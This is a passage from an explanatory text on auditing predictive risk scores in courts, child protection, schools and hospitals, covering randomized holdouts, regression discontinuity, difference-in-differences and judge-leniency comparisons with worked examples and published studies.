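From the first year's counts, this gives 0.2 − (−0.6), or 0.8 percentage points more mistakes with the score, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also find that the score did not improve the judge's accuracy. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so it would fail if judges told defendants their scores and the defendants behaved differently as a result.

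Ben-Michael and colleagues also ask what would happen if the court always followed the recommendation. In the group with hidden scores, the recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges required it in 25%. No defendant's bail in the trial was set by formula alone, so the data can only bound the answer. The bounds were narrow enough to show that following the formula alone would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crime than the judges made, mostly by requiring cash bail needlessly.

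The final results cover two and a half years of hearings. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the score changed some decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was visible and 58% when it was hidden. But the share of defendants who committed a new crime did not differ significantly (28% with the score visible, 27% with it hidden), and neither did missed court dates, violent crime or days in jail.

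Such a result could mean that the score is poor or that bail does not change behaviour. Griffin and colleagues think both are likely. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail, those with higher scores for missing court missed it only a little more often. The trial weakens the common defence that judges got high scorers to attend by demanding more from them, because only about 5% of defendants seemed to be people whose behaviour depended on the bail decision. The comparison still leaves out defendants who never left jail.

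The small effect on decisions in Dane County was not unusual. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on courts and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child protection

In *Better Together?*, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report a similar experiment they ran in a large Colorado county. Teams of social workers there decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. The teams could look up a score from a tool much like Allegheny County's for a random half of households, while the screen showed no score for the rest. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children.

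Households were often reported again, and they kept their original assignment when this happened. The comparison is therefore between having the tool throughout and never having it. If each new report had triggered a new random assignment, many families would have switched groups.

Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records from the whole state, so the agency's own decisions did not determine the outcome. Children whose scores were visible had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries than the others (an average of 0.15 against 0.21), with a wide margin of error, from about 6% to 51%. The share of children in the worst 1% on a combined index of harm also fell. Hospital visits for cancer and COVID-19 did not change, which makes it less likely that families with visible scores were avoiding hospitals.

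The injury result comes from the 3,431 children reported in the first year, a restriction Grimon and Mills had not planned. They added it because the county let the teams see every child's score when the trial ended, so children who joined late spent little time in the trial before the hidden group's scores became visible. The finding also held in the full sample. In 61 cases, a child in the hidden group had a visible score after a change in the family, which would tend to make the measured benefit too small.

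Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often, so the benefit did not come from following the score. Their notes suggest that teams with the score gave more attention to the new allegation, other children in the family and who had custody. Grimon and Mills estimate that a rule requiring investigation above a certain score, like the default in Allegheny County, would probably not help, because teams with the score were good at recognising high-scoring children who were in little danger.

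A trial like this therefore shows that the tool helped, but not that its ranking was accurate. Any prompt that made the teams slow down might have worked. A third group that got a meaningless number would have tested this. The hidden scores do provide some separate evidence of accuracy, because among children whose scores were hidden, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment. The score could not have influenced their care, although the teams' own investigations could have.

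Staff followed the score more closely in another trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and fewer children had later maltreatment referrals. The rise in placements is experimental evidence for the worry that a tool like Allegheny's helps bring about the outcome it predicts. The fall in later referrals is better evidence of benefit, but part of the fall may occur because children in foster care no longer live with the families that people were reporting.

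### The people who go without

The obvious objection to a holdout group is that some people suffer harm that staff knew how to prevent. In the example, 6 people have the event for the sake of the audit. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, examine the practice under the main principles of medical ethics, which are doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating people fairly. They also discuss consent and truth-telling. A doctor who can't see a patient's score can't tell the patient what it is when asked.

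The objection is weakest before anyone knows whether the score helps. Doctors call this uncertainty equipoise, and it is the usual justification for a medical trial. The trials above show that the uncertainty is real, since hiding the score did no measurable harm to defendants in Dane County but probably led to injuries for some children in Colorado. Once a trial has shown a benefit, a continuing holdout needs a different justification.

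Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues offer such a ground. They argue that without a holdout group, the hospital ends up with an inaccurate score for everyone, which does more harm in total. They accept that this argument fails if it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, and they think holdouts are easier to defend for milder conditions such as tooth decay. Their formula also adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. The women held out this year would bear the harm so that women who become pregnant later could get a better score.

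If a clinic has staff to help only 150 of the 200 people flagged, 50 will go without help anyway. Choosing those 50 by lottery gives the auditor a holdout group without reducing the number of people helped, and the standard error of the group's outcome rate is 7 percentage points. But if staff can tell which people need help most, a lottery may leave some of those people without it. In that case the auditor could let staff fill most of the places and draw lots for the rest.

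In a system like VioGén, withholding protection from women at high risk would be indefensible, but the police could offer extra protection to some randomly chosen women rated low risk. That would measure the effect of the extra protection on them without reducing anyone's protection. It would not test the accuracy of the high and extreme levels.

Trials are also slow. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, argue that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to clinical AI because they take a long time and assume a fixed product, while the algorithms keep changing. Dane County's trial of a pre-trial risk score was also slow. The county planned to provide the score for all eligible defendants from 3 January 2020, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019) in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The final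 results, which showed no benefit, came four years later.

A hospital that cannot train all its wards at once could randomise the launch by drawing lots for the order and switching the score on ward by ward over several months. The wards still waiting would lose nothing they already had, and they would run the score in silent mode, so the hospital would learn both how accurate the score is and what changes when staff can see it.

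However, a short launch can detect only large effects on common outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in new crime from 28% to 25%, a trial that assigns defendants one by one needs about 3,400 in each group. At Dane County's first-year rate, enrolling that many would take about three and a half years.

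## Comparing cases around a threshold or a launch date

Many agencies launch a score for everyone at once, so an auditor who arrives later cannot randomize who is scored. The auditor may still be able to make a fair comparison between people just above and just below a threshold, whose scores are almost the same, or between people who arrived a few weeks apart, before and after the launch. Researchers call such situations natural experiments.

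### The jump at the threshold

Suppose a hospital flags every patient with a predicted readmission risk of 20% or more, and staff follow up with them after discharge. A patient at 20.1% gets the follow-up and a patient at 19.9% does not, although their risks are practically the same. If 20% of the patients just below the threshold are readmitted and only 12% of those just above it are, the follow-up prevents about 8 readmissions per 100 patients at that level of risk.

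This method is called regression discontinuity. With S for the score, c for the threshold and Y for the outcome, the effect of the flag is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = c] = (event rate just above c) − (event rate just below c)

where each rate is the value that the recorded rate approaches as scores get closer to c from that side.

Regression discontinuity assumes that risk changes smoothly with the score, both with and without the intervention, so that only the flag can cause a sudden jump at c. It does not need overlap, which fails when staff act on every flag, and it works best when staff obey the threshold strictly. The patients just below the threshold also provide a small test of the prediction. Their predicted risk was 20% and 20% of them came back, so the score was accurate at that point.

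Few patients land exactly on the threshold, so the auditor fits a straight line to the outcomes on each side and measures the gap where the lines meet it:

Y = α + τF + γ(S − c) + βF(S − c) + error

F is 1 for flagged people and 0 for everyone else. The event rate on the unflagged side of the threshold is α, and τ is the jump. The slope of the unflagged line is γ, and β is the difference between the two slopes. The auditor includes only people whose scores are within a chosen distance of c, called the bandwidth. A narrow bandwidth leaves few people to study, and a wide one can make a curve in the risk look like a jump.

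Staff can bias the comparison by manipulating scores. If nurses raise the score of a patient who worries them from 19% to the 20% threshold, the patients just above the threshold will be sicker than those just below. The auditor would then see too many scores just above 20% and too few just below. Age, past illnesses and other facts that the flag cannot change should not jump at the threshold. The outcome should not jump there in a period when nobody acted on the score. The auditor also has to check that no other service starts at the same score.

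The result applies only to people near the threshold. For patients with a predicted risk of 70%, the records contain only outcomes with the follow-up, and the jump at 20% does not establish what their outcomes would have been without it.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Starting in fifth grade, the system uses more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Pupils get a high-risk label if their estimate is more than about 3 percentage points below 78.5%, and a low-risk label if it is more than about 3 points above. The rest get a moderate-risk label. About 11% of pupils are labeled high risk and about 6% moderate risk.

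Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 eighth-graders. The on-time graduation rate was 97% for low-risk pupils, 83% for moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% for high-risk pupils. The AUROC was 0.80.

They then compared pupils on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. They found no pile-up of scores there, and the pupils on the two sides had similar attendance, family income and racial make-up. The effect of the high-risk label on graduation depended somewhat on the bandwidth:

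| Distance from the threshold | Pupils | Estimated rise in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 points | 952 | 5.7 points | −4 to 15.5 |
| Within 1 point (main analysis) | 1,888 | 4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Within 2 points | 3,461 | 2.4 points | −2.5 to 7.3 |

Every interval includes zero, so the label may have had no effect, but it may also have had a large one. For comparison, moving a pupil from a school at the 35th percentile for graduation to one at the 85th would raise the pupil's chance of graduating by about 5 points, if the school alone determined that chance.

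A score can sort pupils this well without any proven benefit because sorting and benefit are measured with different comparisons. The 27-point gap is between large groups of pupils with very different lives. To measure the benefit, an auditor has to detect a gap of a few points between nearly identical pupils, and fewer than 1% of the pupils were close enough to the threshold to be included in that comparison. If the true effect is 4.8 points, an auditor would need about four times as many pupils near the threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

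The label also has no automatic effect on the help a pupil gets. The department recommends, but does not require, that schools attend to high-risk pupils first, and each school decides what help to give. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and money to turn a warning into effective help.

The estimate can also test the explanation that a score looks wrong because people acted on it. Wisconsin's scores were too pessimistic. One group of white pupils had a predicted chance of graduating of about 35%, but 80% of them graduated. For extra help to explain that gap, it would have had to raise graduation by about 45 points, and the upper end of the interval for the effect at the threshold is 12 points. The label's effect could be larger for pupils far below the threshold, but it would have to be almost four times that upper end.

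Even if the scores were proven to help, Wisconsin might not need one for each pupil. Perdomo and colleagues trained a second model that used only facts about schools and districts, and took the 11% of pupils whom each model ranked as most at risk. In the group chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen by school and district. They argue that help that raised the graduation rate by 5 percentage points would add about as many graduates in either group. That assumes the help works equally well for both groups, which the threshold comparison cannot test.

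### A hospital alarm with a clearer result

Stanford Hospital uses Epic's Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100, to predict whether a patient will suddenly get worse. The hospital updates the score every 15 minutes. On four wards, a score of 65 triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were told to meet and work through a checklist.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients above and below the alert threshold, using the 963 whose highest score was within 7 points of it. The alert led to a 10.4-percentage-point reduction (interval 0.8 to 20.1) in the share of patients who had an emergency team called, were moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest.

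A further analysis made the same comparison among patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to staff, and found no significant jump at the threshold of 65 (an increase of 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1). Hospitals that run a score in silent mode to check its accuracy can therefore also use that mode to check a regression discontinuity.

The result is still fragile. The interval includes zero if the bandwidth is wider than 9 points, and the estimated fall in hospital deaths at the threshold was only 0.4 points, with a margin of about 6 either way. Staff also decide whether to call an emergency team. A nurse and doctor who have just met at the bedside may see less need to call one, so no event would be recorded even if the patient was no better off.

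Using each patient's highest score causes another problem. An alert that works might stop the score from climbing further, so the highest score would be partly a result of the alert. Gallo and colleagues saw no pile-up of scores at 65, which is some evidence against this.

### Before and after a launch

The launch date allows a comparison of everyone the score affects, including people far from the threshold. If 12% of a hospital's patients have the event in the year before a launch and 9% in the year after, the simplest estimate of the effect is a fall of 3 points. But treatment may have improved everywhere. Suppose a second hospital, which has no score, went from 11% to 10%. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts that change:

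effect = (after − before, with the launch) − (after − before, without it) = −3 − (−1) = −2 points

This comparison is valid if outcomes at the two hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the score, an assumption known as parallel trends. Auditors usually check whether the outcomes moved together in the years before the launch, but they cannot check whether the outcomes would have continued to do so without the score.

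Allegheny County's screening tool for reports of child neglect has had two such evaluations. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the August 2016 launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards, allowing for existing trends. Among children whom screeners sent for investigation, a larger share either had further action taken by investigators or were reported again within 60 days. Part of this gain faded with time. Among children whom screeners did not send for investigation, slightly more may have been reported again within 60 days. The share of children investigated had been falling before the launch and stopped falling afterwards.

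The evaluation counts these results as accuracy, although the agency itself decides whether to take further action. The county also changed other rules when it launched the tool. Staff previously had to visit any household with a child under 7 before dismissing a report, and the new rule lowered that age to 4.

The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared the months before the launch with October 2019 to March 2021, when screeners had a newer version of the tool. The rate of removal from home within 180 days of an investigated neglect report fell by 2.7 percentage points. Reports of abuse provide a comparison because state law requires the county to investigate them whatever the score. The removal rate after those reports fell by 1.5 points. The tool might explain the difference of about 1.2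 points.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effect from that of the policy changes, or determine what would have happened without COVID-19. Most of the second period fell during the pandemic. Abuse reports are an imperfect guide to how the pandemic affected neglect reports. School closures, for instance, may have hidden neglect from teachers more than they hid serious injuries from doctors.

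### The racial gap in investigations

A difference-in-differences analysis can also compare two groups that both got the score, to find out whether it affected them differently. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, did this with more than 100,000 reports to Allegheny County from 2010 to 2020. Their model, in outline, is

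investigated = β₀ Black + β₁ Post + β₂ (Black × Post) + other facts about the report

Black is 1 if the report involves a Black child, and Post is 1 if the report came after the launch. β₀ is the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children before the launch, and β₂ is the change in that gap afterward. Before the launch, screeners investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about white children, by 10.9 percentage points. The gap then narrowed by 2.0 points, or 19%. Among reports with the same risk score, the gap was 5.9 points before the launch and narrowed by 2.7 points, or 46%.

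The gap narrowed most at the top of the scale, where the tool recommends an investigation by default. It fell there by 8.8 points, or 83%, and much of the change seems to have come from more investigations of high-scoring white families. Treating families with equal scores equally is an improvement only if the score means the same thing for both groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues make no claim about whether children were better off. Two of them, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool.

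For decisions after the investigation, a triple-difference design tested whether the gap between Black and white children changed more for neglect reports than for abuse reports. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 3 points. Investigators never see the score, so the narrowing must have come from a change in which families screeners sent to them.

Estimates for the same tool can differ even in direction. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the share of investigated neglect reports that led to an open case rose by 8.8 points after the launch, while Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found in their 2023 evaluation that it fell by 8 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues adjusted for each calendar year, so their figure mainly reflects the change around August 2016. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figure compares periods more than three years apart. Depending on which estimate they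 read, an auditor could conclude that the tool did or did not send investigators more serious cases.

### A comparison built from old data

When a hospital system switches a score on everywhere at once, it has no hospital without the score to use for comparison. Some researchers then train a model on patients from before the launch and use it to predict what would have happened to later patients without the score.

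*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint from May 2026, applies this method to Epic's sepsis model, whose accuracy earlier audits had disputed. It covers 86,884 hospital stays before doctors could see the score and 14,254 in the four months afterwards. In the later period, 1.21% of patients died, while a model trained on the earlier stays predicted 1.82%. Long stays (5.56% against 7.95%) and antibiotic use (43.5% against 47.0%) were also less common than predicted.

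The comparison is fair only if the old relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes would have held without the score. If care improved for other reasons, the old model would predict too many deaths. The earlier period also includes a full winter, while the later one runs from 21 August to 26 December and misses the coldest months. Adjusting for season is hard with one winter of data.

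The size of the gap, about 87 fewer deaths than predicted, is another reason for doubt. If sepsis was about as common as in the two Michigan studies, at 5 to 7% of stays, between 700 and 1,000 patients would have had it. To prevent all 87 deaths, the alerts would have had to cut the death rate among those patients by roughly 9 to 12 percentage points.

A study of a different sepsis model, COMPOSER, estimated a much smaller effect. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments in San Diego. They reported that COMPOSER reduced deaths by 1.9 points, and more than half of that depends on the forecast:

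| Death rate among patients with sepsis | |
|---|---|
| Recorded before the launch | 10.3% |
| Forecast for the five months after it, without the score | 11.4% (interval 9.8% to 13.0%) |
| Recorded in those five months | 9.5% |

The recorded rate fell by only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from the forecast that deaths would have risen.

Closer watching could explain the rest of the fall in the death rate. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients per day before the launch and 7.9 per day after it. If the extra patients were mild cases that nurses would previously have missed, counting them would lower the death rate without saving any lives. Leaving them out gives a death rate of about 10.5%, no lower than before. However, winter infections could also explain the extra patients. Typical severity at diagnosis did not change, which is evidence against the extra patients being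 milder cases.

An auditor can test the model by pretending that the launch happened earlier. In the Epic study, the auditor could train the model on stays up to, say, April 2024 and predict deaths for May to August, before doctors saw any scores. If the model predicted too many deaths in those months too, the later gap would not be evidence that the alerts reduced deaths. A ward-by-ward launch would have given stronger evidence, since other changes that autumn would also have affected the wards still waiting for the alerts.

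### Suicide risk among US veterans

Before-and-after comparisons are most misleading when a score selects people in crisis. The US Veterans Health Administration has run a programme called REACH VET since 2017. Each month, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a model uses 61 variables from patients' health records, including past suicide attempts, to list the 0.1% of patients at highest risk of suicide at each facility. Clinicians are expected to review each listed patient's care and contact them.

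Recent crises raise the score, so people tend to join the list just after one, and many would have improved anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Listed patients made on average 0.88 fewer emergency visits in the six months after joining than in the six months before. Most of that drop would probably have happened without the programme, because the patients the same model would have listed in 2014 and 2015, when no programme existed, made 0.78 fewer visits.

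McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, dealt with this by using a triple difference. They compared listed patients with those in the next risk tier, the top 0.3% to 0.1%, and then compared that difference with the same difference before the programme. For the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt, the changes from the six months before listing to the six months after were:

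| | Top 0.1% | Next tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme (2017–18) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| Before the programme (2014–15) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| Change linked to the programme | | | −2 points |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the full 10-point change would have appeared to be due to the programme. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimated reduction from 2 points to 5. This is a surprisingly large change for two variables, and it suggests that the estimated benefit depends heavily on the statistical model. Trends before listing were also not fully parallel, although the remaining differences were close to zero.

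Closer attention may also lead clinicians to document more attempts, which would hide part of the benefit, as McCarthy and colleagues note. Death counts taken from death certificates do not have this problem. The facilities' own reports would be inadequate because they identify only about one in three suicides among patients in the system, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*.

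The programme showed no effect on deaths. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 listed patients (0.28%) died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) in the earlier period. But the study was too small to settle the question. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that detecting a 10% reduction would take at least 430,598 observations, about three times as many as they had.

*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), a later review, followed more patients for up to two years and again found no effect on suicide or other deaths. At 12 months, the estimate for suicide ranged from a 6% reduction to a 67% increase. Detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients. Slow adoption explains less of this result than of the first. Staff tried to contact 43% of listed patients in March 2017 but 99% by September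 2021, and the review included patients listed up to June 2021.

A separate audit of the predictions, *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (2025), reports a PPV of 0.05% for suicide and a sensitivity of 1.9%. Preventing suicides among listed patients would lower both figures, but is unlikely to explain why they are so low. If the programme had prevented half of those suicides, the PPV without it would still have been only 0.1%, and the sensitivity under 4%.

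Sensitivity is low in large part because the list is short. When developers first tested such a model, the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores died by suicide at 30 times the average rate, so a list of that length would include only 3% of all suicides. The Veterans Health Administration switched to a new version of the model in June 2025, and the two evaluations of the programme's effects cover only patients whom the old version selected.

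## Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Unlike staff who follow a threshold, bail judges decide case by case, and some release far more defendants than others. An auditor can use this difference because a lenient judge's records include the outcomes of people a strict judge would have jailed. The intervention here is detention, so Y(0) is the defendant's outcome if released.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Selective Labels Problem* that selective labels are hard to correct because judges act on information missing from the data. The defendants they release can therefore differ from those they jail, even when the records match. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 60 who came to the hearing with family, and 6 of them miss court. The judge jails the other 40, of whom 16 would have missed court if released. An auditor who assumes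 that the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones will expect 4 of them to miss court instead of 16. This error is due to unmeasured confounding, and more data on criminal history will not remove it if the difference comes from family support.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method that avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 cases at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 90 of them fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, and 72 fail to appear.

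The auditor takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and ranks them by score. The auditor then removes the 100 with the highest scores, as if the court had jailed them too. That leaves 800 people, the same number the strict judge released. If 30 of the 100 had failed to appear, 60 failures remain.

| Who goes free | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
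| The lenient judge's choices | 900 | 90 |
| The strict judge's choices | 800 | 72 |
| The lenient judge's choices, minus 100 people at random | 800 | 80 |
| The lenient judge's choices, minus the 100 highest scores | 800 | 60 |

The strict judge jailed 100 more people and so had 18 fewer failures. Jailing 100 more at random would have prevented 10 failures, and jailing the 100 with the highest scores would have prevented 30. The auditor can therefore compare the score with the court's existing decisions. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the decisions an organisation would make without a model, which in bail cases are the judges' own decisions.

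The 60 failures come from a combined rule: the court jails everyone the lenient judge jailed, then uses the score to choose 100 more. A court that relied on the score alone would release some of the people the lenient judge jailed, say 40. To keep 800 people free, it would have to jail 40 more from the group the judge released, of whom perhaps 10 had failed to appear. That leaves 50 known failures, plus an unknown number among the 40 the judge had jailed. The score alone would still produce fewer failures than the strict judge unless at least 22 of those 40 failed to appear.

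The gap of 12 failures could also be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 22 either way with 1,000 cases per judge. An auditor would need about 6,700 cases from each judge to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, so in practice the auditor would have to pool cases from several lenient judges.

### When the judges are not comparable

Contraction requires the judges to get similar cases. If the lenient judge works on days when the court hears mostly minor charges, the count of 90 failures may be low because the defendants were low-risk. Removing the highest-scoring defendants from this lower-risk group would then make the score look better than it is. Auditors can compare judges within the same court and period, and check that defendants' ages, charges and past records are similar across judges.

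The lenient judge must also release a larger share of defendants than the rule being tested would. An auditor can use a judge who releases 90% of defendants to test any rule that releases a smaller share, but not one that releases 95%.

Release must also have the same effect whichever judge orders it. Suppose the lenient judge's court sends text reminders that prevent a quarter of missed dates, and the strict judge's court does not. Without reminders, there would have been 80 failures under the score instead of 60, which is more than the strict judge's 72.

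Economists call the assigned judge an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the decision. The most lenient judge's records give the tightest lower bound on how many defendants would fail to appear if all were released. In the example, that bound is 90 of 1,000 such defendants, compared with 72 from the strict judge's records. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves this result for decision-makers in general.

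A court that randomises who sees the score, as Dane County did, does not need to compare judges. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, considers Ben-Michael and colleagues' methods better than the rules of thumb evaluators use for selective labels.

### New York's bail decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used variation between judges to study bail decisions in New York City. The study trained a machine learning model on defendants whom judges had released, and used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to deal with the missing outcomes for defendants who were jailed. In one simulation, a court that followed the model's ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Every category of crime fell, including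 violent crime, and the court could also reduce racial disparities while making these gains.

Contraction alone cannot establish gains like these. If the court jails the same number of people but chooses them differently, it must release some defendants whom judges had jailed, and nobody observed how those people would have behaved. The second estimate also involves releasing more people than most judges do. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) reports an average release rate of 73% in the city. Cutting jailing by 41.9% would raise that to about 84%, so only judges who released more than 84% of defendants could provide a direct test.

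The simulations also assume that the court follows the model, but the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that real judges who see such scores have changed their decisions little.

### Judges with other aims

A judge may also jail someone for reasons unrelated to the outcome that the score predicts. Suppose the strict judge jailed some people who were accused of attacking a partner but would have attended every hearing. An audit that counts only missed court dates would treat their detention as a mistake, even if it prevented violence. Comparing judges and scores at the same release rate removes the effect of general leniency, but not the effect of a judge's special concern about one kind of defendant.

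Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges may care most about violent crime or racial inequity, so the reductions in every category of crime matter. If the model had reduced missed court dates by releasing more people who commit violent crimes, its advantage might only have reflected judges' different priorities.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) addressed this objection in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* by testing whether any plausible set of aims could explain the judges' decisions. New York judges are meant to base detention on the risk that a defendant will fail to appear, which narrows the possible aims. If a judge regularly releases people with a high risk of missing court while jailing similar people with a low risk, different aims become a less convincing explanation. By one estimate, at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes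 in predicting who will fail to appear. This is a lower bound, so some of the remaining judges may make such mistakes too.

### A judge who releases everyone

Arnold and colleagues used differences between judges to test whether a score treats white and Black defendants differently when they would behave the same way. This required knowing how all defendants would behave if released. No judge releases nearly everyone, so they extrapolated from judges with high release rates to a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who would.

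In the contraction example, 9% of the people the strict judge released failed to appear (72 of 800), compared with 10% for the lenient judge (90 of 900). The failure rate rises by one percentage point as the release rate goes from 80% to 90%, so extending a straight line gives 11% at a release rate of 100%. That would mean 110 failures in 1,000 cases, including 20 among the 100 people the lenient judge jailed. The procedure resembles regression discontinuity, where an auditor also extends a line to a point with no data.

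Extending a line magnifies chance errors, and with only these two judges the margin around the 11% would be more than 4 points either way. Arnold and colleagues had 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, which the courts had divided among 268 judges. They built a model to predict misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. Race was not among its inputs. They set its threshold so that it would release as many people as the judges did. The last row of the table follows from dividing the second row by the first:

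| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and the model recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Share of those who would commit misconduct that the model would release | 65% | 49% |

The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points, so differences in that potential explained only about a quarter of the original gap. Most of the 7.9 points came from defendants who would commit misconduct if released, because the model recommended releasing a much larger share of the white defendants in this group.

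If Arnold and colleagues had looked only at released defendants, their estimate would have been 1.2 points lower. They conclude that selective labels caused little bias in this measure. This may be partly because New York judges release most defendants, so an auditor could expect a larger bias in a court that jails half of its defendants.

The extrapolation fills in outcomes for people in jail, but it does not correct for how the police and courts record outcomes for people who go free. New arrests count as misconduct, so if the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, some of the difference between 34.6% and 43.6% comes from that closer policing. The true gap between people who behave alike would then be larger than 7.9 points.

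### Correcting the score

In a later paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, the same economists used judge leniency to repair a score as well as measure it. They considered scores that add up weighted facts, as most pretrial tools do. For such a score, the racial gap between people with the same potential for misconduct is

Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ

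where β is the weight on each input and Γ is the racial difference in that input among people with the same misconduct potential. Suppose Black defendants have on average half a conviction more than white defendants who would behave identically, because of past policing. If each conviction adds 3 points to the score, this input adds 1.5 points to the gap.

To remove the gap, they subtract Γ from each Black defendant's inputs and refit the model. Γ depends on how jailed defendants would have behaved, so they estimate it by extrapolating across judges. In New York, a conventional model gave Black defendants predicted risks 2.5 points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The corrected model eliminated that difference and reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%, because it no longer learned from released defendants alone.

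A court might not be able to use the corrected model because it adjusts inputs according to race, which could expose the court to a claim of unequal treatment under US law. The conventional model could expose the court to a claim of unequal effects.

### Defendants whom every judge jails

Extrapolation is weakest for defendants whom no judge would release. Suppose that in the two-judge example, the last 100 people told the court they planned to flee, and 60 of them would have failed to appear. The true failure rate would then be 15% (150 of 1,000 defendants), but the straight line gives 11%, and no one could detect the error from the judges' records.

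If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, the data don't show what those defendants would have done if released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, identified this as a separate limit on the methods of Lakkaraju and Kleinberg. They suggest adding these cases to the data with the judges' shared decision in place of the missing outcome, so that a model learns that such defendants are high-risk. This is reasonable if judges agree because they are right, but the model would also learn any prejudice that all the judges share.

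This problem grows if judges begin to follow a score, because even the lenient judge will then jail high scorers. Contraction can still test the score's ranking of moderate-risk defendants, but not the highest scores.

### Judges who are strict about different things

A judge's overall release rate can hide differences between kinds of cases. One judge may release almost everyone accused of theft but jail most people accused of drug offences, while another does the opposite. Many studies that use judges as an instrument assume monotonicity, which means that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge releases.

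Contraction still works when monotonicity fails, because it compares total failures at equal release rates. But the auditor cannot then say that the strict judge's extra detentions prevented 18 failures among a particular 100 people. The two judges may have detained largely different people, so the 18 is a net figure.

Arnold and colleagues do not need monotonicity either, but they need a dependable relationship between judges' release rates and the misconduct rates among people they release. Suppose the strict judge in the example predicts better than most, so that 7% of released defendants fail to appear instead of 9%. Extending the straight line to a release rate of 100% would then give 13% instead of 11%, although the defendants are the same. With many judges, differences in skill average out, unless the more skilled judges also tend to be stricter.

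### Accuracy and fairness when outcomes are missing

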